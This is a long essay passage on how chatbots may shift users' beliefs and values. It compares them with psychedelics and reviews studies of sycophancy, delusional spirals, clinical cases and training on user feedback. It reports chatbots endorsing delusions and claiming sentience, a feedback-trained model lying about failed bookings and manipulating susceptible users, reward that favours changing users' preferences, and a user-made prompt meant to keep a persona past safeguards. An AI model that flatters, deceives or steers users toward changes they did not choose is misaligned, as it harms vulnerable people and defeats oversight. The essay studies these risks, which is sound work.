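Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. The lawyer's evening conversations about her family would fall into the riskier group.

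These figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still pass.

Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs usually escalated. A user would mention a suspicion or a theory, Claude would endorse it with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would build on the endorsement. Some users came to see ordinary events as proof of organised stalking, and others believed they were prophets or had solved famous problems in physics. Claude usually agreed with false claims the user had already proposed, as the sycophantic bot does in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, and seldom invented them itself.

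The potential for distortion changed less during conversations about values, and in most of them it stayed about the same throughout. Users asked for verdicts on their partners, relatives and colleagues, or on their own behaviour, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude supplied the verdicts, and users rarely disputed them. The users' values may still have changed, because the distortion rating measures how much a person defers to the chatbot, not how her values have moved. For example, twenty equally strong verdicts could change the standard she uses to judge the next case.

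### Why the method could miss changed values

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief or become surer of one. Some had acted on it by ending a relationship, confronting a supposed conspirator or filing documents. In another 0.018 percent, or about 270 conversations, users regretted something they had done under Claude's influence. Many had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and later felt the words weren't theirs.

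They found no confirmed case of distorted values in this sample, but the test for values was much stricter than the test for beliefs, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. A belief counted as distorted if it was false and sincerely held, even if the user never regretted it, and most of those affected went on believing. A distorted value counted only if the user had taken it from the chatbot, later regretted or disowned it, and blamed the chatbot's influence, all within the same transcript.

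The lawyer could not have met that test. Her priorities changed over eight months and many conversations, and she is glad they did. The rating instructions class a change as "genuine moral learning" if the user has reflected on the chatbot's view and feels that the new position is her own. If a chatbot changed a user's values thoroughly enough, the change would therefore not appear in the count, because she would judge it by her new values and find nothing to regret.

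The difference arises because a rater can check a belief about stalkers against the facts, but has no such check on how much a career should matter. Regret is one of the few visible signs that a change in values has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses people who never notice the change or never return to complain. They compare this to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later. Their separate sample of user feedback seems to have included a few cases of distorted values, because they report an approval rate for them.

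The study is therefore good evidence that some people act on beliefs a chatbot has helped to distort, but it provides almost no evidence about how often chatbots change people's values.

### What users approve of

The feedback sample consisted of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. The positive share was above average for interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions, and for those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users' actions or values had actually been distorted, largely because the definitions of these categories required regret.

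A thumbs-up is a weaker endorsement than the lawyer's because it records only whether someone liked an exchange at the time. She still approves of her new priorities a year after turning down the promotion. But the ratings show that people can be pleased with a conversation that has misled them.

Developers can use such judgments to train a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations in which the user invites the chatbot to confirm a doubtful belief, pass moral judgment or make a decision. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of them. If the model gave higher scores to replies that took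 over the user's judgment, the proportion of these among the selected replies should have risen as the sets grew. It hardly changed, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies much.

In one conversation, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten all day asks the chatbot to decide what to do next. The preference model scored a reply made up of firm orders at 0.84, and one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user at −0.14. Many tired people would also prefer the orders. Taking over someone's judgment can help on a bad afternoon but can be harmful if it becomes a habit, and a score for a single reply doesn't reflect that difference.

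### Nineteen people and their chatbots

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied far fewer people in much more depth. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. Where the model was known, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. These logs show each person's conversations over time, whereas Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation.

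Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others through journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Like the Johns Hopkins survey that advertised for people whose beliefs had changed, the study can describe such cases but can't show how common they are.

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person in some way. About half developed pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. In 21 percent, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. One participant died by suicide. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

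After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they otherwise did. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have been more likely to express affection and to keep talking.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines who was influencing whom, using logs from the same people. The researchers used an AI model to label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one later, and how quickly that effect faded. They measured time in turns, counting each message from whoever is being influenced as one turn.

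| Influence | Time for the effect of one message to halve | Messages where the accumulated effect raised the odds of delusional content by 65 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 turns | 47% |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 turns | 28% |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 turns | 30% |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 turns | 13% |

Users and chatbots appeared to influence each other. A statistical model in which each affected the other fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed their users. Users had a strong immediate effect on chatbots that faded quickly, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer.

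"Longer" here means a half-life of about one message, so the result doesn't show that chatbots' influence lasted for days or weeks. The influence could still build up, because a new delusional message often arrived before the previous one's effect had worn off. Once the chatbot's influence on a user had risen, it tended to stay high for about nine of the user's messages.

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on what it wrote next, which makes sense because those messages stay in the context. The simulated bot in Chandra and colleagues' study reacts only to the user's latest opinion, so its replies would change if she changed her mind. A real chatbot with two hundred messages of prophecy in its context may keep prophesying even if the user starts to have doubts.

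These patterns in timing don't prove causation. If a user and a chatbot spend an afternoon on a theory of everything, both will keep endorsing it partly because it is the topic of the conversation. The labels also capture what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Someone may repeat a claim while doubting it, or stop mentioning it because they now take it for granted.

### Spiral communities

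Some people who believe they have awakened a conscious being inside a chatbot have formed groups online. Outsiders often call these groups "spiral" communities, after a symbol that recurs in the chatbots' mystical writing. Members post what their chatbots write and exchange texts meant to bring back a particular persona in a new conversation.

One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for such a text, a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations and refined it along the way. The chatbot described the result as "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". The ordinary explanation is that the pasted text becomes part of the context and the network continues in the same style, which looks to the user as though the same being has returned.

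A community can make this more convincing. Sharma and colleagues describe users who believed they had a cosmic mission and cited matching answers from other AI systems as further evidence. But chatbots trained on much of the same text and given similar prompts will often produce similar answers, so a group that shares its prompts can keep generating apparent confirmations. Counting these answers as independent evidence is the same mistake the lawyer makes in the earlier table by counting one source four times.

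People at a psychedelic ceremony may also leave with a shared interpretation, and those who felt close to the group seem to change their beliefs more. But they go home when the ceremony ends, while someone in a spiral community can ask for more confirmation at any time.

The values of people in these groups may have changed less than their behaviour suggests. Members come to care intensely about something that meant nothing to them before, and Moore and colleagues found that participants often feared that a company would erase their chatbot. But a woman who has always cared about conscious beings, and now believes that her chatbot is one, is acting on a value she already had. If she lost the belief, she would probably stop being concerned for the chatbot. Deep value change would be easier to recognise if she stopped believing that the chatbot was conscious and still lived by the priorities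 she had learned from it.

### A delusion that resolved and returned

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first detailed clinical cases. The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

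She began using GPT-4o when she was 36 hours short of sleep from being on call. She asked it, among other things, whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up another night, gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something".

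A few hours later, doctors admitted her to a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated and believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. The delusions disappeared completely with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She also went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked with it at length about a man she liked. Three months later, the delusions returned.

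| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | Not taking one | Had stopped taking it |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
| Time in hospital | 7 days | 3 days |

Several things changed together, so the case cannot show whether the symptoms faded and returned because chatbot use stopped and resumed. Sleep loss and stimulants can each contribute to psychosis, and both were present both times. Stopping an antipsychotic can also allow psychosis to return. The recurrence is especially weak evidence that the chatbot was the cause, because Pierre and colleagues report that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

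The evidence against the chatbot is stronger for the first episode. The logs show it adding details and reassurance as the belief took shape, unlike a television or radio that features in a patient's delusion. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it helped the delusions form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the woman's care, told Live Science that it was unlikely to be the only cause. Both views can be right, because the chatbot may have turned a sleepless, grieving woman's hope into a particular false belief without being able to do the same to someone who was rested and well.

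News reports usually call such cases "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that this is not a clinical diagnosis, and Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that it shouldn't become one. They think the term is too broad because it covers both new illness and the worsening of existing illness. It also groups delusions by subject, although the same kind of delusion can occur in disorders that need different treatment. For example, a patient who thinks her neighbours are spying on her might have schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, and the diagnosis would be just as uncertain if she thought a chatbot was spying on her.

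Nielsen and Osler are more concerned about a gradual process they call "existential drift". Other people normally anchor a person's sense of what is real, partly by disagreeing with her. An agreeable chatbot can feel like another person who shares her world, so she still feels anchored while her outlook becomes more and more private. This can happen without delusion or illness. The lawyer, for instance, might come to feel that any sensible person would see her firm and her marriage as she does, though she has asked only the chatbot. Existential drift is a philosophical idea that nobody has yet measured, but it is closer to deep value change than Ms. A's case is.

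Case reports are poorly suited to finding changes like this. Doctors saw Ms. A because she was agitated and out of touch with reality, and they could tell she had recovered when she no longer believed she was talking to her brother. A healthy person whose priorities shift over eight months has no reason to see a psychiatrist, and a psychiatrist who did see her would have little to treat and no reason to publish. The clinical literature would look much the same whether such changes were common or almost nonexistent.

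### Chatbots during drug trips

People sometimes take psychedelics and talk to a chatbot at the same time. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that people were using chatbots as "trip sitters", the sober companions who normally look after someone on a psychedelic. According to Al-Sibai, in *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs*, some used ordinary ChatGPT, while others chose specialised bots such as TripSitAI and The Shaman. Cost is one likely reason. GreenState notes that a legitimate psychedelic therapy session can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and that professional sitters are very hard to find outside the few US states that regulate psilocybin.

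6AM Group's *People Are Using AI Chatbots to Guide Their Psychedelic Trips* reproduces an account from *Wired* of a 36-year-old first responder in Atlanta, referred to as Trey. He had struggled with alcohol for 15 years and quit in December, but found it hard to stay sober. In April he took 700 micrograms of LSD, about seven times a typical recreational dose, with an AI journaling app called Alterd as his sitter. He says his craving changed afterwards.

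We can't tell from Trey's story what the app contributed. He had already gone months without drinking, he took a very large dose, and he wanted to change. He also chose an app designed for people exploring altered states, so its replies may have reinforced his expectations. Journalists are also more likely to hear from people who had a striking experience than from people for whom little happened.

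The drug and the chatbot together could have a stronger influence than either alone. In the earlier equation, a loosened prior alone took the lawyer to 0.5, as did heavily weighted testimony alone, and the two together took her to 0.8. Here the drug would loosen the prior and the chatbot would supply the testimony.

The experiment by Duerler and colleagues suggests a more specific risk. LSD made volunteers move further toward other people's opinions only when those opinions were already close to their own. A sycophantic chatbot offers opinions close to the user's own. If the effect carries over from rating pictures to thinking about one's life, a person on LSD might be unusually responsive to a chatbot that agrees with her. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the volunteers thought the opinions came from a group of people.

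A chatbot sitter also changes what happens after the drug wears off. A human sitter may remember a few things a user said, but a chatbot with a memory feature may retain whatever she typed at the peak and bring it up weeks later in an unrelated conversation. The chatbot could then treat a passing idea as an established fact about her. But a written record would also let her reread the idea when sober and decide that it was nonsense.

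In one of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, a user discussed the psychedelic DMT and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. The drug, the chatbot and an existing interest in religion may all have played a part, but it is impossible to tell from the transcript how much each contributed.

### What small effects mean at scale

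OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In October 2025 the company put its weekly users at 800 million, which would make that about 560,000 people.

The estimate of 560,000 people is based on possible signs of psychosis or mania in what they write, and it doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them ill. Among 800 million people, a great many would be psychotic or manic in any week even without a chatbot. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total, because some of the same people will appear week after week. The figure shows how many people in a fragile state may be talking to a single product, and so how many a change to that product could affect.

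Far fewer people use psychedelics than chatbots. The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health estimated that about 10 million Americans aged 12 or over used a hallucinogen in 2024, a category that also includes drugs such as ketamine and MDMA. About 80 times as many people used ChatGPT each week. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers a year in one country and the second a week worldwide. The experiences also differ in intensity. A person might take psilocybin once in a decade and remember it for life, while most chatbot conversations are about everyday tasks such as writing an email or finding a recipe.

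The direction of the effects matters as much as the number of people affected. Suppose 100,000 people each have to choose between a promotion and more time with their families, and some influence reverses 2 percent of their decisions. If it pushes people in unrelated directions, about 1,000 people will switch to each option, and the totals will hardly change. If it pushes everyone the same way, up to 2,000 more people will choose the same option. In both cases, 98 percent of people decide as they would have anyway, and nobody can tell from their own life whether the influence is pushing everyone the same way.

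The influence of psychedelics is partly systematic, since the same few drugs act on the same receptor and people who report changed values mostly describe moving toward concern for others. But the content of the experience varies with the people present, the culture and the person's expectations. No one can alter all psilocybin sessions at once, whereas a chatbot's developer can alter nearly all of its conversations, as OpenAI did when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic for users everywhere. Different companies' chatbots may also share a bias, since all three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people toward personal ambition.

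Sycophancy complicates this picture because a chatbot that agrees with everyone should push people apart, as the fully sycophantic bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. People would become more extreme, but in opposite directions, so their changes would partly cancel out in the population average.

But agreement about particular cases can still favour one general principle. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, people complained about different parents, spouses and managers, and Claude often took the user's side. It told some users in conflict with their families that they "don't owe them anything". That answer implies that a person's own needs come before her obligations, whatever the quarrel is about. If many people hear it often enough to adopt it as a rule, a chatbot that only ever agrees with its users could still move many of them towards the same values.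 Testing this would require measuring the same users' values over months and recording the verdicts they received.

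## Tests of AI systems: whether the influencer is optimising

In a psychedelic session, psilocybin loosens a person's beliefs, but it acts on a receptor and has no aims. What she comes to believe while it is active depends on her own history, the facilitator, the other people in the room and the culture they share. Anyone worried about undue influence at the lawyer's retreat would therefore start with the guides rather than the drug.

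A chatbot may do both jobs if it can bring on the philosophical vertigo described earlier and then offer its user something new to believe. Psilocybin stays the same molecule whatever people say about it, but a developer may build the next version of a chatbot partly from users' reactions to the last one. If users respond better to replies that change them, later versions may change people more, even if nobody at the company wants that.

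People who say that chatbots "optimise" their users may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **Training rewards replies that users like.** Researchers can check this by examining the ratings that developers use, and by testing a model before and after the training that uses them.
- **This training changes users as a side effect.** Showing this takes human participants. Researchers would randomly assign them to versions of a chatbot with and without the training, then measure whose beliefs or values moved and for how long.
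- **The system pursues a change in users as a goal.** A pleasing reply that happens to change someone is not enough. The system would have to select replies for the change they bring about, for example by accepting worse ratings today in return for a more easily pleased user next month.

### How approval can reward changing the user

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to earn the highest total rating over a series of evenings with the lawyer. She mostly wants help with her career, and she rates that help 5 points an evening because legal strategy is hard and the chatbot's advice is only fairly good. She rates conversations about her family 3 points on each of the first three evenings because she finds them beside the point. By the fourth evening she cares more about them, and the chatbot is good at sympathetic conversation, so she rates them 8 from then on.

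| Evenings | Total for career advice | Total for talking about family |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 | 50 | 65 |

From the sixth evening on, the chatbot scores higher by changing her preference than by serving her original one. All her ratings are honest, and she is more satisfied on the tenth evening, but the total doesn't show that she is now judging by different priorities.

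Carroll, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but their model lets preferences change in response to the AI system. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later exposure at +100. The system's total reward is zero after the second exposure and positive from the third.

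They also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises ratings over a long enough period will cause the change.

One possible remedy is to judge every reply by the values the user had at the start. The chatbot would then keep serving those values even if the user had good reasons to abandon them. Judging every reply by the user's final values is riskier, because the system could then produce whichever values are easiest to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings may resemble this second rule, since people rate a reply after it has affected them. They compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does best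 by doing nothing.

Training a chatbot on one reply at a time would remove the reward for influence that takes many replies, and in the lawyer's case it would keep the chatbot on career advice. But it also ignores delayed harm. Clickbait pleases a reader at once and erodes her trust later, so a system trained only on her immediate reaction will keep supplying it.

All this concerns which strategy would score best. A real training process might never find it.

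### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it is trained on user feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other AI models, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then adjusted the model toward the replies that users liked.

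Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their tickets were booked. It encouraged drug use when users wanted encouragement. In the setting closest to the lawyer's, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so training rewarded the model for changing what users did, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

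In another version, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to identify these users from details in their descriptions and to encourage bad habits only in them. Standard tests for sycophancy showed little difference. Safeguards helped in some settings and backfired in others. When the researchers filtered out problematic conversations, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of travelling.

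The filter may have caused that switch simply by removing the lies, which left discouragement as the best-rated reply. This explanation is simpler than the one the switch suggests, which is that the system had a goal and found another route to it. Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. Some of this text described manipulating users for the users' own good, but they don't treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

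They also tried training over up to ten steps, which could have rewarded a system for accepting lower ratings early to get higher ones later. The training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. So training for approval produced harmful influence on simulated users, but there was no sign of a system giving up immediate ratings to change a user later. Better training methods might produce that behaviour.

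### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described the clearest real case, which involved its own model, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

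Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. Three days after the release began, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

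This account is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Nothing in the account suggests a plan to change anyone, and it doesn't include any measurement of how the update affected users' beliefs.

In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should reduce flattery that people soon tire of. In the lawyer's example, however, the longer period makes changing her an effective strategy. A developer who trained on her satisfaction after ten evenings would favour the chatbot that had shifted her priorities.

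### Where the agreeableness comes from

Approval ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models, using the copies their developers had published from each stage of training. After learning from example answers, and before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase followed a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, when one model, OLMo 3, went from agreeing with 82 percent of users' stated opinions to agreeing with 94 percent.

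Dropping the thumbs-up button would therefore not make chatbots impartial. Approval could still influence training, since the people who choose example answers may choose ones they find pleasant. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so larger commercial models may behave differently.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines how validating the replies were in three large collections of human judgments between rival replies. In the collection with the strongest preference for validation, the preferred reply was more validating than the other 35.5 percent of the time and less validating 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two collections were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of this preference was reasonable, because people often preferred agreement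 when the user was right.

In moral and personal disputes, by contrast, when a user made an invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less validating reply. So whether training rewards flattery in these disputes depends on whom the developer asks and how. In the test described earlier, Anthropic's preference model neither encouraged nor discouraged replies that took over the user's judgment.

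Memory had a larger effect than the training the team tested. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers the lawyer could therefore become more agreeable to her over eight months without further training.

### Whether agreeable chatbots move people

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: one told to put accuracy first, an ordinary one, and two told to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary one 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 percent. The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four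 versions.

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same. But how often they changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. With about 50 people per version and at most seven exchanges per question, the study could have missed a modest effect.

In a larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It offered 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat.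 A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest.

Participants also found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The opening replies of 102 other models showed no trend toward more sycophancy over time. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, these results suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement they now get. If so, user approval gives developers little reason to add flattery and some reason to keep the current amount.

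These were short decisions, mostly about money and policy, and participants did not return to them every evening for months. Making people's judgments more alike is also a form of influence. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate, which is a good reason to welcome it. But on a question of values, a chatbot that drew everyone toward the same balance could change many people's values while seeming moderate to each of them.

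### How newer models respond to delusions

Several tests show how models treat a user whose beliefs have already gone wrong. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) reused conversations from 18 of the 19 people in the chat-log study described earlier. Each model received up to 20 consecutive messages, ending with one from the user, and wrote the next reply. Another AI model then checked the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

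| Model | Replies with delusional behaviour | Replies that build a personal or romantic relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The drop from the original conversations to the GPT-4o retest is partly a selection effect. The researchers had picked stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so the same model would probably look better on a second attempt. The retest also lacked the original product's memory and hidden instructions. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 is fairer because both took the same test, and GPT-5.4 did much better.

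Progress has not been steady, however. GPT-4 Turbo, which preceded GPT-4o, scored 32.3 percent for delusional behaviour. A low score on one measure also does not make a model safe. A small Qwen model had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 9.9 percent, but discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4.

An extra 100 messages of conversation history raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time, rising to 41.1 percent with 350 extra messages.

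In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, the psychologist Luke Nicholls and colleagues found that a longer conversation history can also make a model safer. One of the researchers had played "Lee", an isolated and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an earlier chatbot. The team gave five models none, some or all of this conversation, followed by prompts such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation. Across all three conditions, the average was 1.91 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2. Claude and GPT-5.2 challenged the delusion more as the history grew.

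The studies used different models and methods, so their results may not actually conflict. Lee's story also becomes more obviously delusional as it goes on, which gives a cautious model more to react to. The real conversations may contain fewer signs of delusion, and a user like the lawyer would show almost none.

The improvement had begun by 2025. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 0 (challenging a delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). GPT-4o averaged 1.08 and GPT-5 averaged 0.42.

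### Everyday pressure on current models

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) covers milder cases that are closer to ordinary use. A simulated user pressed eight recent models over five messages to endorse something unjustified, for example that a colleague had missed a deadline on purpose. Grok 4.6 gave in or flattered the user in 26.2 percent of conversations, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 64.4 percent, the highest. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply. The researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in normal use.

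An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4 to 3.1 percent and Gemini's from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, but it also made the models colder. In conversations that tested for empathy, Gemini ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared 41.8 percent of the time, up from 5.5 percent. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9 percent without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules.

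A few lines of text can therefore change how readily a chatbot gives way. But all these tests score only the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users. The simulated users have no values to change, and the real users in DelusionEval had finished their conversations long before the test. A model could pass every test and still help to change the lawyer's priorities, because she never asks it to endorse anything false. The tests also don't measure whether a model is aiming to change its users. That would require giving it repeated chances to accept a lower rating now in exchange for a user who is easier to please later, and checking whether it took them more often as the later reward grew. Without such evidence, the claim that chatbots are trying to change people's values remains speculation.

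### What developers and guides stand to gain

Developers also train against sycophancy. OpenAI's main reward signal helped restrain it before the April 2025 update. The company later withdrew the update and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls credits Anthropic and OpenAI with real effort to reduce the risk of delusions, but also points to commercial incentives that work against this effort. A user who feels close to a chatbot may trust it more, so features that increase intimacy and engagement could make its mistakes more persuasive.

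Safer chatbots also influence people. In the conversations with Lee, Claude used the relationship established in the chat to urge him to step away and call someone he trusted. Most people would approve, but this is still an attempt to change what a user does. It is also more deliberate than flattery, because a developer trained the model to protect people in distress.

Human guides are not neutral either. A retreat earns money from guests who come back or recommend it to friends. A guest who arrives wanting to sleep better may leave sleeping no better but convinced that ceremonies matter more than her salary. She is a better customer than a guest who sleeps well and never returns. This resembles the example of the lawyer's ten evenings, with bookings in place of ratings. Nobody at the retreat has to plan it. If retreats that change their guests in this way fill their places and others close,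 the surviving retreats will tend to be good at producing such changes.

Some guides plan the changes they cause in people. A guru may want followers, money or sex, and can work toward them for years while adjusting to each student. The LSD tests in MK-Ultra also aimed to control people's minds. There is thus much stronger evidence that some human influencers pursue a change as a goal than there is for any chatbot in these studies.

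The comparison still fails when it comes to how the influence improves. A retreat's staff learn slowly, from a few hundred guests a year, and a guest's family can look up who runs the retreat and ask them what they want. Some facilitators are also bound by professional rules. A chatbot's developer can learn from millions of ratings, and the lawyer cannot tell from her evening conversation which ratings shaped the reply she is reading.

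## Philosophical arguments: whether later approval justifies the change

Both lawyers are glad they changed. They are adults, their new priorities are respectable, and nobody else seems better placed to say how they should live. It is tempting to conclude that nothing went wrong, by an argument like this:

1. Whether a change in someone's values is good for her depends on how it looks from her own point of view.
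2. After the change, she approves of having been changed in that way.
3. So the change was acceptable, even if nothing she learned gave her a reason for it.

The second step requires endorsement of the method as well as the outcome, so being glad about the outcome may not be enough. In *Transforming Others* (2015), Dana Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can enjoy the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble. Similarly, the lawyer could love her new life and still object if she learned how much the chatbot's flattery had contributed to it.

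### Love, grief and upbringing

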